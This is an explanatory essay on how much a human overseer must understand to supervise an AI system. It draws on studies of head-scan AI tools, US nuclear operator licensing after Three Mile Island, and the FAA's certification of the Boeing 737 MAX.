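# How Much a Human Overseer Must Understand to Supervise an AI

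## What supervising an AI involves and what there is to understand

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning people, called overseers, to watch an AI system at work and step in when it goes wrong. It is a common safeguard in medicine and hiring, AI companies apply it to their own research, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk. The laws and company policies that create the overseer's job seldom specify how much the overseer has to understand.

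A radiologist on an emergency shift receives a CT scan of a patient's head, along with the output of an AI tool that searches such scans for bleeding inside the skull. The tool has marked nothing. She looks through the images, sees no bleeding either, and signs the report. Her review protects the patient only if she could have found a bleed that the tool missed, so she has to be able to read a head scan. This is domain knowledge, meaning knowledge of the task itself rather than of the machine doing it.

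Domain knowledge does not tell a radiologist how far she can rely on the tool. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) compared three tools on the same 3,902 emergency head scans from a Stockholm hospital, 176 of which showed a bleed. All three had regulatory clearance in Europe and the United States, but one caught 61% of the bleeds, another 64%, and the third, from the company Aidoc, 90%. About one in 54 of the scans that the weakest tool passed as clear contained a bleed, against one in 218 for Aidoc's. The weakest tool also put 85 of its 110 false marks on or near the falx, a fold of membrane between the two halves of the brain, where Aidoc's put only 7. A radiologist who knows this can dismiss such a mark quickly. Believing it may harm the patient, for instance if a doctor then withholds blood thinners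 from an older patient who needs them.

System knowledge is knowing what a particular system can do, where it fails and how to stop it. This knowledge can be hard to get. Two of the three vendors in the Stockholm study asked for anonymity, so a hospital that has bought one of the weaker tools cannot find that out from the published results. Järlevi and colleagues recommend that hospitals test a tool locally before using it.

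### Monitoring and intervention

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Oversight has two parts, monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means observing the system's behaviour and comparing it with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Intervention means acting on the results of monitoring, for example by correcting an output, halting a process, passing a case to someone else or retraining the system. The overseer may also be the user, as the radiologist is.

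Monitoring can fail because the telling sign never reaches the overseer, because she doesn't notice it, or because she misreads it. Better understanding helps most with misreading, but it doesn't help when the software never displays the sign.

How much an overseer needs to know also depends on what the oversight is for. Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and the harder goal of relying on it exactly when it is right, so that person and machine together do better than either alone. An overseer can do well at the second and still fall short of the third. In a study of 3,409 head scans in Moscow, *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists who could consult an AI tool's output caught all 45 of the bleeds that the tools missed, and raised 4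 false alarms to the tools' 293. That is nearly faultless error-catching, but the radiologists also missed 12 bleeds, all of which the tools had flagged. Because consulting the tool was optional, we can't tell from the figures whether the radiologists overruled those flags or never looked at them. Overruling is at least plausible, given a 2026 survey of 65 radiologists, *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, in which half trusted their tool when it agreed with them and only two people trusted it when it contradicted their first impression.

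*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight differently, as the extent to which an actor understands the process of AI research and exercises informed control over it. This definition makes understanding one of the two parts of oversight. Gaube and colleagues treat understanding as a means of reducing harm, so other means could also reduce it. Defining oversight as monitoring plus intervention is more useful for asking how much an overseer must understand, because it doesn't assume the answer.

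### Three layers of oversight

One person rarely does all of this. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks across many cases and changes the system, or the way people work with it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Their worked example is an AI tool that reads head scans:

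| Layer | Who does it | What they watch | What they can do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The reporting radiologist | One patient's output, against the images and the clinical history | Ignore or override the output, seek a second opinion, escalate | How to read a head scan; the tool's intended use, limits and typical failures |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety and quality teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of disagreement, shifts after software updates | Retrain or recalibrate the tool, narrow its use, suspend it | Clinical risk assessment, incident investigation, how the system performs over time |
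| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, adverse-event reports, use outside the approved purpose | Order retraining, restrict or withdraw approval | Medical device regulation, auditing, safety evaluation |

One layer of supervision cannot replace another. Based on the Stockholm figures, Aidoc's tool would miss fewer than one bleed per hundred scans on average, and the weakest tool fewer than two. A radiologist who reads a hundred scans alongside one of these tools therefore can't tell from her own experience which sort she has, however good her eye. Someone who compiles the results of several thousand scans can easily tell, but learns of a missed bleed too late to help the patient.

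A single fault can also look different from each layer. In another of Gaube and colleagues' examples, an AI system scores job applicants from recorded interviews, and its automatic transcripts get worse when the audio is poor and the applicant's first language is not English. The hiring manager can spot a garbled transcript for one person. Seeing that scores are lower for a whole group takes a technician with aggregate data, and judging whether the result is unfair treatment takes a compliance officer. None of them needs all of the others' knowledge, but each has to know enough to recognise what to pass on.

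The researchers constructed these examples rather than observing real hospitals or employers. The examples also list kinds of competence without specifying how much of each is needed. The radiologist's list, for instance, includes understanding the tool's limits but sets no level she must reach.

### Five things an overseer might understand

People who disagree about whether an overseer "understands the AI" are often talking about understanding different things. They could mean at least five: the task, the system's capacities and failures, its internal workings, the consequences of intervening, and the procedure for checking the system's output.

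The task is the most familiar of these, and understanding it can require more than technical training. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that some risks are impossible to judge without knowledge of social or cultural norms.

An overseer who knows an AI's capacities and failures can use that knowledge to decide where to direct limited attention. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups from psychology and computer science twenty minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or about fifteen seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they used what they had learned about the AI's weaknesses to look for points it had wrongly awarded. They also asked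 for more insight into its capabilities and decision process. Because the workshops recorded participants' experiences rather than error rates, they are stronger evidence of what overseers want than of what improves oversight.

The radiologist can know that a tool tends to mark the falx without knowing what in its neural network produces the mark. That may be enough for daily work, but it isn't enough when an error has no visible cause. One of the Stockholm tools put 17 marks in places where expert reviewers could find no structure or image fault to explain them, and it is hard to predict from the outputs alone when that will happen again.

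An overseer also needs to know what an intervention will do. A safety officer tired of false alarms might want to suspend Aidoc's tool, but would first need to know that in Stockholm it found 17 of the 24 bleeds the first reader had missed.

The checking procedure is the easiest of the five to overlook. At the Stockholm hospital, the on-call radiologist, usually a trainee, reads every scan first, and a certified specialist then reads it again. The first reader found 86.4% of the bleeds and the second found 95.5%. Anyone who relies on the second reading should know that it can come days after the first, and that both readers missed the same eight bleeds. A person can know how a check works, what it catches and what it misses without being able to do the task, and the reverse is also true.

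### Why understanding is not enough

An overseer could have all five kinds of knowledge and still be useless. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives none, and neither does an organisation that disregards what the overseer decides.
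- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would lead to.
- Self-control: the person can choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so uneventful that the mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, and has no conflicting interest that outweighs it.

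On this account, understanding is necessary because it is part of epistemic access, but epistemic access is only one of four conditions. Even if the radiologist understands the scan and the tool perfectly, she cannot protect patients if hospital rules stop her from overriding the output or a long queue leaves her seconds per scan, and teaching her more about the tool would fix neither problem. She also fails to protect them if long success with the tool has led her into automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without adequate checking.

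Sterz and colleagues also hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible. If so, an organisation that gives the job of oversight to a person who cannot understand the situation gets no protection and cannot fairly blame that person for failures. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that overseers could become scapegoats for failures that designers or managers caused.

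The account is a conceptual argument, and its practical weakness is the word "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues say that overseers need only enough knowledge to achieve their objectives, not perfect knowledge, and that the amount varies with the context. They deliberately leave open how effective oversight must be in a given context. That is reasonable for a definition, but a hospital or a regulator has to choose the level of effectiveness it requires.

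### The capability gap

In the head-scan case, the AI and the human readers are close in ability. Aidoc's tool did about as well as Stockholm's first readers and somewhat worse than the specialists. Because people and machines tend to miss different bleeds, each can catch some of the other's errors. Supervision is harder when there is a large capability gap, which is the difference in ability between an AI system and the person or weaker system supervising it.

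Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, models oversight as a game between an overseer and a system of unequal ability, and measures the gap by giving each an Elo rating for that game, as in chess. On the standard Elo scale, the chance of winning depends only on the difference in ratings. If the system leads by D points, the overseer wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)), which is 50% when D is zero and about 9% when D is 400. A player's rating in an oversight game rises with general ability, but only over a middle range. Below that range the player is too weak to play the game, and above it extra ability stops helping. The same gap in general ability can therefore matter a great deal for one oversight task and little for another. The overseers in this work are AI models, and the results do not show where a human would sit on the scale.

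An extreme case comes from mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that he had produced with the company's model Claude. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof runs to millions of lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and that Alpöge published no explanation in ordinary mathematical prose. The organisation behind Lean and the Mathlib Initiative confirmed the proof the day after its release, so mathematicians know the theorem is true but cannot follow why.

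Their confidence comes from the checking procedure, which itself takes some understanding to use. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, warns that AI-written Lean code is good evidence only after it passes certain tests, and that nobody had yet run these tests systematically on many of the results OpenAI released in October. Someone has to make sure, for example, that the statement the computer checked is the theorem people care about. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object instead that a proof ought to give human beings insight and that this one does not. They may be right about what mathematics is for, but their objection applies less clearly to an overseer, whose job is to keep errors from getting through.

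Overseers can fall behind an AI for reasons other than its ability. Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. They suggest that automating AI research could widen this gap by producing results that people find hard to understand, by producing more than people can review, or by taking away the hands-on work through which researchers learn to spot errors. Automation could also narrow the gap, because AI systems leave fuller records than human researchers do, and people with less routine coding to do would have more time for review.

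Regulators and researchers have given very different answers to the question of how much an overseer must understand:

- Nuclear regulators expect operators to master the plant they run.
- Aviation regulators delegate much of their checking, and need enough expertise to judge the people who do it for them.
- Bank supervisors want directors to know enough to challenge what managers and specialists tell them.
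- The EU AI Act asks for an understanding of a high-risk system's relevant capacities and limits.
- Some proposals would have overseers show, without AI help, that they understand the work they approve.
- Others hold that a sound check, one that rarely accepts a false claim, can take the place of understanding.
- The most pessimistic view is that no understanding which people could feasibly reach will be enough.

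## Nuclear operators must master the plant they run

Much of the safety equipment in a nuclear power station is automatic. If cooling water runs short, for example, emergency pumps start by themselves. Control room operators watch this equipment and step in when it fails, so they are overseers in much the same sense as the radiologist. But they must meet a far stricter competence standard (a rule about what a person must know or be able to do before taking on the role). In the United States, nobody may work a power reactor's controls unsupervised without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator. At nearly all plants this is a personal licence, and applicants must show that they can recognise what is going wrong in that particular plant and run it by hand.

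### What the crew at Three Mile Island misunderstood

The best argument for this standard is the accident at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to its steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown, at first about 6% of full power, and that heat has to be removed. A relief valve had opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close.

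The emergency pumps came on automatically about two minutes in, as they should have, but the operators soon throttled them back. A gauge showed water rising in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates pressure in the cooling system, and they had learned in training never to let that tank fill. They concluded that the system held too much water. But the pressure was also falling, which meant that water elsewhere in the system was turning to steam. Water no longer covered the core, and about half the core melted.

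President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. Its October 1979 report concluded that the accident would have stayed minor if the crew had left the emergency cooling on. The commission blamed the crew's mistake on poor training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents. It thought the training might have been adequate for normal operation, but found that even the senior operators did not understand the plant well enough to handle events this confusing.

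These operators held NRC licences, the plant's training met the NRC's standard, and its candidates had scored above the national average in the licensing tests. But the tests did not cover what the operators needed to know, and the simulator they had practised on could not reproduce a rising water level together with falling pressure.

Other people did know it. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, warned colleagues that the same mistake at a plant running at full power could uncover the core. The warning did not reach the control room at Three Mile Island before the accident.

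The accident shows why it can be dangerous to give people the power to intervene in a system they don't understand well enough. The automatic system was responding correctly, and the overseers turned it down. The reactor would probably have fared better if nobody had been in the control room for the first two hours. Written procedures only partly solve this problem, because someone still has to recognise which one applies, perhaps within minutes and from instrument readings that seem to conflict.

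The industry improved its procedures and equipment as well as its operators' understanding. Before 1979, emergency procedures generally required a crew to identify the accident before following the instructions for it. Plants replaced these with symptom-based procedures, which tell the crew how to keep the core cooled even if nobody knows what broke. They also improved control rooms and simulators. These changes coincided with the improvements in training, so we can't tell how much the operators' better understanding contributed to the industry's later safety record.

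### How an operator gets and keeps a licence

*Operators' Licenses*, Part 55 of the federal energy regulations, sets the licensing rules for existing plants. Under the July 2026 version in the eCFR, the government's online code, an operator may work the controls, and a senior operator may also direct other operators.

An applicant first needs a medical examination. The applicant's employer, the company that runs the plant, must certify that the applicant has completed its training and that it needs another operator. The applicant must also have performed at least five significant control manipulations, meaning actions that change the reactor's power or reactivity (its tendency to speed up or slow down the chain reaction), at the plant or on a simulator of it. Part 55 does not require a university degree.

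Operators then take a written examination that draws on 14 topics, ranging from the physics of fission and heat transfer to how safety systems fail and the plant's emergency procedures. They must know both the plant's operating limits and the reasons for them. The examination for senior operators adds seven topics, including how to assess the state of the plant and choose the right procedure.

The NRC sets the pass marks in its examination manual, NUREG-1021, whose current edition is *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (Scheetz, Buchanan and colleagues, 2021). Operators answer 75 multiple-choice questions and need 80%, or 60 correct answers. Senior operators answer 25 more, and need 80% overall and 70% on the extra questions. A new operator can therefore meet this standard of "mastery" with one question in five wrong, and in principle those errors could include every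 question on a small topic. The Kemeny Commission criticised a similar weakness in the examination of its day, in which candidates could fail the part on emergency procedures and still pass on their average mark.

The operating test is harder to pass on book learning. Candidates walk through the plant with an examiner and then work in a simulator, showing that they understand the necessary actions and can perform them. The test draws on 13 items, such as explaining the significance of an instrument reading, responding to an alarm, running the emergency cooling and working as part of a team. A simulator that copies the plant's control room must respond as the real plant would in normal running and in accidents, and the company must keep testing it and correct any differences. A candidate who fails may reapply after two months, then after six more, and after that only every two years.

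The company may write the tests, and may also run and grade the written examination, but the NRC has to approve the tests beforehand. According to the NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), the agency recently made general reactor theory part of each plant's own examination and tied the grading of mistakes in the operating test more closely to how much they matter for safety.

A licence lasts six years, covers only the plant named on it and ends when the holder leaves the company. To stay active, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short has to spend 40 hours on shift under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant, before returning to the controls.

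Operators also requalify continuously, in cycles of up to two years, with a written exam each cycle and an operating test every year. Like airline pilots, they rehearse emergencies they may never face. Under the standard programme, they practise losses of coolant, electrical power and feedwater every year, and events such as a stuck control rod every two years. A plant may instead use a programme based on an analysis of its operators' jobs, if the NRC approves it.

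The NRC may soon loosen these rules. In September 2026 it proposed a broad revision of its reactor regulations. The revision would add flexibility in licensing control-room staff, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the planned date for the final rule.

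### Overseers who do not run the plant

After Three Mile Island, the NRC also required every plant, from 1980, to have a shift technical advisor on duty. The advisor needed a degree in engineering or science, or equivalent knowledge, and training in how the plant behaves in an accident. Because the advisor did not work the controls, they could think about the state of the whole plant while the operators dealt with alarms. The NRC meant this as a stopgap until operators' training and control rooms improved. In 1985 it allowed plants to give the job to a senior operator with the right qualifications. Plants that do this keep the knowledge in the control room but no longer have someone whose only task is to think about the plant as a whole.

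NRC inspectors oversee the company rather than the reactor. Under the agency's inspection manual, new inspectors complete set reading and supervised inspections, take reactor technology courses with exams and simulator sessions, and then answer questions before an oral board. Qualified inspectors still could not take over a shift, but their job does not require it. They sample the plant's work, compare it with the rules and pursue whatever looks wrong, usually with days or weeks to do so. They need to know enough to recognise a problem and a poor explanation of it.

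British regulators describe another kind of overseer, the "intelligent customer". Nuclear companies buy a great deal of technical work from contractors but remain responsible for safety. Under guidance from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, a company should therefore know what work it needs, specify it, supervise it and judge whether the result is acceptable. In its safety requirements, the International Atomic Energy Agency likewise expects a company to understand clearly what it is buying. The organisation as a whole needs this capability, so no single employee has to have all of it.

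A hospital that buys an AI tool for reading head scans is in a similar position. It can't build the tool, but it can decide which errors matter most, test the tool on its own scans before paying for it, and refuse it if the results are poor.

### Plants that do not depend on their operators

Part 53, an optional set of US rules for new nuclear plants, relaxes the standard for some reactors. It took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The relaxed rules apply to what the NRC calls a "self-reliant-mitigation" facility. Plants whose safety depends on human action still need individually licensed operators.

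The eCFR lists the criteria under *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, and they are demanding. The plant must meet its safety targets in the accidents analysed without relying on human action. Its safety features must not need human intervention when equipment fails, and no credible human error may disable them. Three Mile Island would have failed that last requirement because its operators were able to turn down the emergency cooling. The plant must also not need important human actions even as a backup layer of defence.

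At such a plant, the eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* gives a "general licence" to anyone employed at the controls who follows the conditions. The company still has to train and examine its operators under the eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, but it has much more freedom in how to do it:

| | Individually licensed operator, Part 55 | Generally licensed operator, Part 53 |
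|---|---|---|
| How the person gets a licence | The NRC issues it after the person passes the tests | Comes with the job |
| What the tests cover | Topics listed in the regulation | Topics from the plant's own analysis of the job |
| NRC's role in initial tests | Approves or writes each one | Approves the programme in advance and may attend |
| Retesting | Written examination in each cycle of up to two years, operating test every year | At an interval in the approved programme |
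| Staying in practice | Fixed minimum of shifts per quarter | The plant's own programme |

Some of the old standard remains. Simulators must still match the plant's current fuel load, and an operator who fails a requalification examination comes off duty until they pass. Operators must also be able to understand the plant's data, evaluate an emergency and start a shutdown, according to CustomsMobile's *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*, an unofficial copy of the rule. The NRC may go further for microreactors. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that a separate proposal, Part 57, would support autonomous operation.

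Part 53 suggests a way to set a minimum for overseers in general, which is to require enough understanding to reliably do whatever safety depends on them doing. A developer who wants to employ less knowledgeable overseers would then have to show that no serious harm follows if the overseer does nothing, and that the overseer can't easily cause harm by doing the wrong thing. Part 53 also requires the company to ensure that the plant continues to meet the criteria, so a design change could bring back the stricter standard.

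Few AI systems that have a human overseer for safety reasons would pass this test. The head-scan tools would not, because a bleed that the tool misses will harm the patient unless a person finds it. Organisations often add human oversight because nobody has shown that the system is safe without it. In those cases, the reasoning behind Part 53 supports a demanding standard for the overseer, even though the rule relaxes requirements.

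### Can an AI overseer master the system?

The main objection to borrowing the nuclear standard is that it assumes a well-understood machine. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that existing licensing schemes, including the one for nuclear operators, certify knowledge of engineered systems whose theoretical principles people understand well. State-of-the-art AI systems are less well understood. Engineers can calculate what a reactor will do when a valve sticks, build a simulator from those calculations, and mark an operator's response as right or wrong. No comparable theory predicts what a large AI model will do with an unfamiliar input, so an examiner often has no established correct answer to mark against.

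Bodkin and colleagues accept this limit in their proposal, in which auditors would question AI researchers about their work. The researchers would need to thoroughly understand a contribution's design and behaviour, but would not have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry already knows. A licensing examination for AI overseers would need a similar exemption, at least for now.

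I think the objection rules out part of the nuclear standard and leaves a good deal standing.

 

System knowledge can come from testing as well as theory. Operators can't melt down a reactor for practice, but anyone with access to an AI model can run it on thousands of difficult cases and count its mistakes. The Stockholm study did this for head-scan tools, and an examiner could ask a radiologist about its findings. These counts are much less informative about cases unlike those in the sample. The operators at Three Mile Island had a related problem because their training simulator left out the combination of readings they later faced.

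An AI overseer's knowledge would also need frequent updating. A nuclear operator's licence covers one plant, and the simulator must be updated when that plant changes. An AI vendor may update its model at any time, and an overseer who has learned the old version's weaknesses may then look for errors in the wrong places. A licence modelled on the nuclear one would cover one version of an AI system, and the overseer would need new tests, and perhaps new training, after each significant change.

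Some AI work has a fairly close equivalent to running the plant by hand. A radiologist who can read a head scan can carry on if the AI tool fails, even if she knows nothing about neural networks. For work like hers, the nuclear standard means requiring domain knowledge, which examiners already know how to test. The standard applies poorly to work that no person could take over, because it is too difficult or there is too much of it. A control-room crew watches one plant or a few reactors. In AI research, Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI already writes at least 75% of their new code.

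Symptom-based procedures may transfer to AI oversight better than mastery does. For example, an overseer could cut off an AI agent that opens files unrelated to its task without first working out why it did so. This works only if someone has chosen the right warning signs in advance and stopping the AI is safe. A radiologist can switch off a head-scan tool and read scans as she did before, but switching off an AI system that is balancing a power grid could cause the harm the overseer was there to prevent. That overseer, like a reactor operator after shutdown, would need to know what to do next.

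## Aviation regulators must be able to judge their delegates

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that a new model of airliner meets its safety rules before airlines can carry passengers in it. The agency has too few engineers to check everything, so employees of the manufacturer make many of the technical findings on its behalf. FAA staff therefore need to know only enough to decide which findings to delegate and to notice when one is wrong, whereas a reactor operator has to master the plant. An intelligent customer in the nuclear industry needs similar knowledge, but the FAA's position is harder because its delegates work for the company whose product they are judging.

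The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-documented failure of this arrangement. One MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down and the pilots could not regain control. Key FAA engineers did not understand the software when the agency certified the aircraft.

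### How the FAA delegates certification

US law lets the FAA hand certification work to qualified private parties. A large manufacturer can hold an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a unit of its own employees acts for the FAA. After the crashes, experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other countries' or regions' regulators examined how this had worked on the MAX. Their findings, in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describe a process with roughly five steps:

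1. The company applies for a certificate and agrees with the FAA which rules apply. A new version of an old aircraft can keep to older rules in areas that the changes don't affect. The first 737 dates from 1967.
2. The company writes certification plans, which set out how it will show that each part of the design meets the rules.
3. The FAA decides which plans and findings to retain and which to delegate to the company's ODA unit.
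4. Members of the unit check tests and analyses against the rules and approve the delegated items, while FAA engineers do the same for the retained ones. If a design raises a new question, the FAA can open an "issue paper", which the two sides must settle before certification.
5. The FAA audits the unit's work. A separate FAA group, which includes pilots, assesses what training airline crews will need.

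The arrangement depends heavily on the third step because the FAA will look closely only at what it retains. Other regulators publish criteria for choosing what to retain, typically how critical a feature is, how new it is and what past experience suggests. The review team found it unclear how items were selected for the FAA's Boeing office to review.

That office had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, to supervise a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people. It assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, some of whom were new engineers with little airworthiness experience. Elsewhere in the agency, a former inspector complained that the group responsible for assessing pilot training had broken FAA rules on training and accrediting its own inspectors. An internal investigation upheld the complaint in February 2019, according to the Department of Transportation.

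There is also a good case for delegation. Most aviation regulators use it, and it gives them access to specialists they could not employ themselves. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, noted that airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. That record doesn't isolate the effect of delegation, but it makes it hard to argue that delegation is generally unsafe. The review concluded that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator is sufficiently involved.

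### What MCAS did

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which affected how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, a small adjustable wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS was software that followed fixed rules and used no machine learning.

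The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could set it off. If the pilots corrected the movement with their electric trim switches, MCAS could activate again. The FAA (2021) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands first among the safety issues it considered before letting the aircraft return to service.

Boeing designed its MCAS software for steep turns at high speed. In March 2016, after flight tests showed poor handling near a stall, Boeing extended the software to low speeds and raised the limit on each stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not revise the safety assessment, because its engineers still regarded high speed as the critical case. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of any later version of the software, including the one on the certified aircraft.

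The original assessment also had problems that an overseer would have needed specialist knowledge to spot. Boeing had classed one MCAS failure as "hazardous", so it had to show that its probability was no more than one in ten million per flight hour. Boeing multiplied the chance of the fault by one in a thousand, a standard figure for the chance that an aircraft is in a less usual part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. The system could therefore fail once in 10,000 flight hours and still pass. The review team objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests.

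### What the FAA knew

In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. A member of Boeing's ODA unit agreed to the plan, according to the *Final Committee Report* that Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote in 2020 after an 18-month investigation.

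At first the FAA delegated about 40% of the MAX's certification plans and kept the safety documents for MCAS. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the certification work to Boeing's unit, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that FAA engineers did not review MCAS in detail until after the Indonesian crash, and that some had never before seen a full account of how it worked.

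Some people at the FAA did know about the 2016 redesign. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* quotes the Transportation Department's inspector general, who found that flight-test staff knew but key certification engineers did not. Together with the House committee's findings, this gives an uneven picture:

| Who | Their part in the safety of MCAS | What they knew |
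|---|---|---|
| Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX | Approved the redesign | Did not know that MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly |
| FAA flight-test staff | Flew the aircraft for the FAA | Knew of the redesign |
| FAA certification engineers | Judged whether the design met the rules | Key engineers did not know of the redesign |
| FAA training officials | Approved the training pilots would need | Did not know of the redesign |
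| Airline pilots | Had to counteract MCAS if it went wrong | Mostly did not know that MCAS existed |

The evidence is mixed on whether the FAA needed more expert engineers. The inspector general's 2021 report found that the FAA relies on manufacturers to identify which changes are significant. Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) describes an FAA analysis, conducted after the first crash, which found that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment. Better engineers reading the same documents would probably have missed much of the danger too.

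MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way, to change how the control column felt to the pilot. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA specialists who knew this would probably have required an issue paper, and that the resulting analysis would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots control with the column. This judgement was made in hindsight, but it shows that the FAA's engineers lacked the understanding of the whole aircraft that they needed to ask about a change Boeing had presented as minor.

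Some of the delegates had seen the danger. In 2015 a member of Boeing's unit asked whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, colleagues discounted another member's concerns about faulty sensor readings. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the concerns never reached the FAA.

Boeing's procedures made it hard for unit members to speak freely to the FAA. They had to try to resolve problems inside the unit first, and to submit a summary of any technical conversation with the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The inspector general also found cases in which the same engineer worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA, according to Aviación al Día, citing Reuters.

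FAA specialists could not always act on problems they understood. The House committee describes FAA managers overruling their own experts about lightning protection on Boeing's 787. More training for the experts would not have changed that decision.

### What pilots had to know and do

Boeing's safety case also treated the pilots as overseers, assuming they would notice and correct a mistaken MCAS activation. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react, and Boeing assumed in its design that pilots would respond within those four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move only about 1.1 degrees in that time, and Boeing expected a pilot to be able to overcome that.

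The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four-second figure. A test pilot knows which fault is coming and how to respond, while an airline pilot on a routine flight expects no fault. The three-second figure goes back to guidance from the 1960s, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Autopilots have since become more reliable, and pilots may no longer watch them so closely. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer to respond than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event.

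In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". Four unit members knew of this, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing also reasoned that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to balance each time.

Airline pilots need a type rating, which qualifies them to fly a particular type of large aircraft. To earn one, they answer questions about the aircraft's systems and show, usually in a simulator, that they can handle normal flight and emergencies. If a new version of the aircraft is similar enough, they can fly it on the same rating after "differences training". The FAA grades this training from A, which pilots can do by reading, to E, which requires a full simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing wanted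 training for the MAX to stay at level B, which allows a computer-based course.

The FAA did question whether the combined effect of the changes would call for more. Boeing replied that the guidance did not require anyone to consider cumulative effects, and the FAA accepted this in January 2016. Two months later, within hours of approving the MCAS redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign approval and the request.

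As a result, the pilots had to recognise a fault in a system that nobody had told them about. The day before the Indonesian crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat worked out what was happening. He told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. His position resembled that of a nuclear plant's shift technical advisor.

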